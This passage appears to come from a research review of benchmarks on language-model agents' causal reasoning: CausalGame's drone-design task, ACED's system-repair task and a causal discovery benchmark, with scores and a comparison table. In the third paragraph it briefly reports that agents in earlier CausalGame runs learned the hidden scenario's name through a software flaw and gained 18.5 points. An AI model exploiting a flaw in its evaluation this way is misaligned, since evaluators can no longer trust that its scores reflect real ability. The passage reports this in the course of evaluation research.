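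*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) hides causes from an agent that designs drones. The agent's historical records cover only drones that survived. In one scenario, a working antenna helps enemies detect the drone, so many survivors have damaged antennas. Strengthening the antenna is therefore a mistake, even though the damage makes it tempting. The agent can test designs on 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a final design.

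The best design would let about 82 per cent of drones survive on average, but the best of 30 models reached only 68.0 per cent. More reasoning made no consistent difference. GPT-5.5 reached 66.8 per cent at its standard setting, 67.8 at a higher one and 65.4 at the highest. These differences are smaller than the variation in each model's results. CausalGame's *Leaderboard* has slightly different figures, with DeepSeek V4 Pro first at 70.9 per cent.

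Agents could not learn what had happened to the missing drones by reasoning more about the historical records. Giving them a balanced sample instead raised average survival from 63.8 to 72.5 per cent. In some earlier runs, agents had found the scenario's name through a software flaw, which raised survival by an average of 18.5 points. Both kinds of new information helped much more than extra reasoning.

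But the agents could also have learned some of the missing information by testing designs, so part of the gap reflects poor experimenting. In about 10 per cent of sessions with the antenna scenarios, agents tried a suitably weak antenna but then submitted a stronger one. It is unclear how much of the gap they could have closed. The 82 per cent figure assumes knowledge of the game's equations, whereas testing a batch of 20 drones gives a survival rate with a standard error of about 10 points. The benchmark's simple baselines do not include an ideal experimenter limited to 200 drones.

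*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a similar problem. An agent has 15 experiments, each covering 400 units, to repair a failing system with about 25 controls, such as a greenhouse or a data centre. A solution is accepted if it achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible improvement and the agent explains the causes correctly. GPT-6 Astra's solutions were accepted in 43 per cent of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol's in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5's in 17 per cent. The table shows how often each model repaired the system, whether or not its explanation was right.

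| What makes the system hard to repair | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confounded signal looks like a cause | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| The records suggest the wrong direction of change | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| The records leave out some cases | 56% | 50% | 58% |
| Only one setting can affect the hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| Two independent causes need fixing | 6% | 0% | 2% |
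| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The second row resembles the running example, where the effect of helping has the wrong sign in the log. The agents could not see the hidden causes, but they could get the evidence they needed by changing the controls. In their first runs, the two GPT models tested the right controls in the helpful direction in almost 90 per cent of cases, despite the misleading records. When they failed, it was usually because they missed the right dose or a second control. For these models, finding a good combination of settings had become a bigger obstacle than confounding. Claude Opus 5.5 tested the right controls in the helpful direction in only 44 per cent of cases.

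More data helped when the data came from experiments. Doubling Claude Opus 5.5's budget to 30 experiments raised its acceptance rate by 13 points. GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41 to 56 per cent when it had access to its whole history instead of only its own notes and the latest result.

Even so, a short program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them repaired about half the systems, nearly as many as GPT-6 Astra. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) also found that a classical algorithm recovered causal graphs better than the language models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They present their results as a check on the benchmark's calibration.

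None of these comparisons isolates the effect of scale, because newer models differ from older ones in training as well as size. The benchmarks also deliberately exclude much of the background knowledge a larger model might have. *Causal Discovery Bench* gives its variables meaningless names, and ACED assigns causal roles to its controls at random, so training on a lot of text about greenhouses helps a model little. With real partners, background knowledge could help a model infer what is missing from a log, but it could also lead to wrong inferences about a partner who is unlike the people described in the training data.
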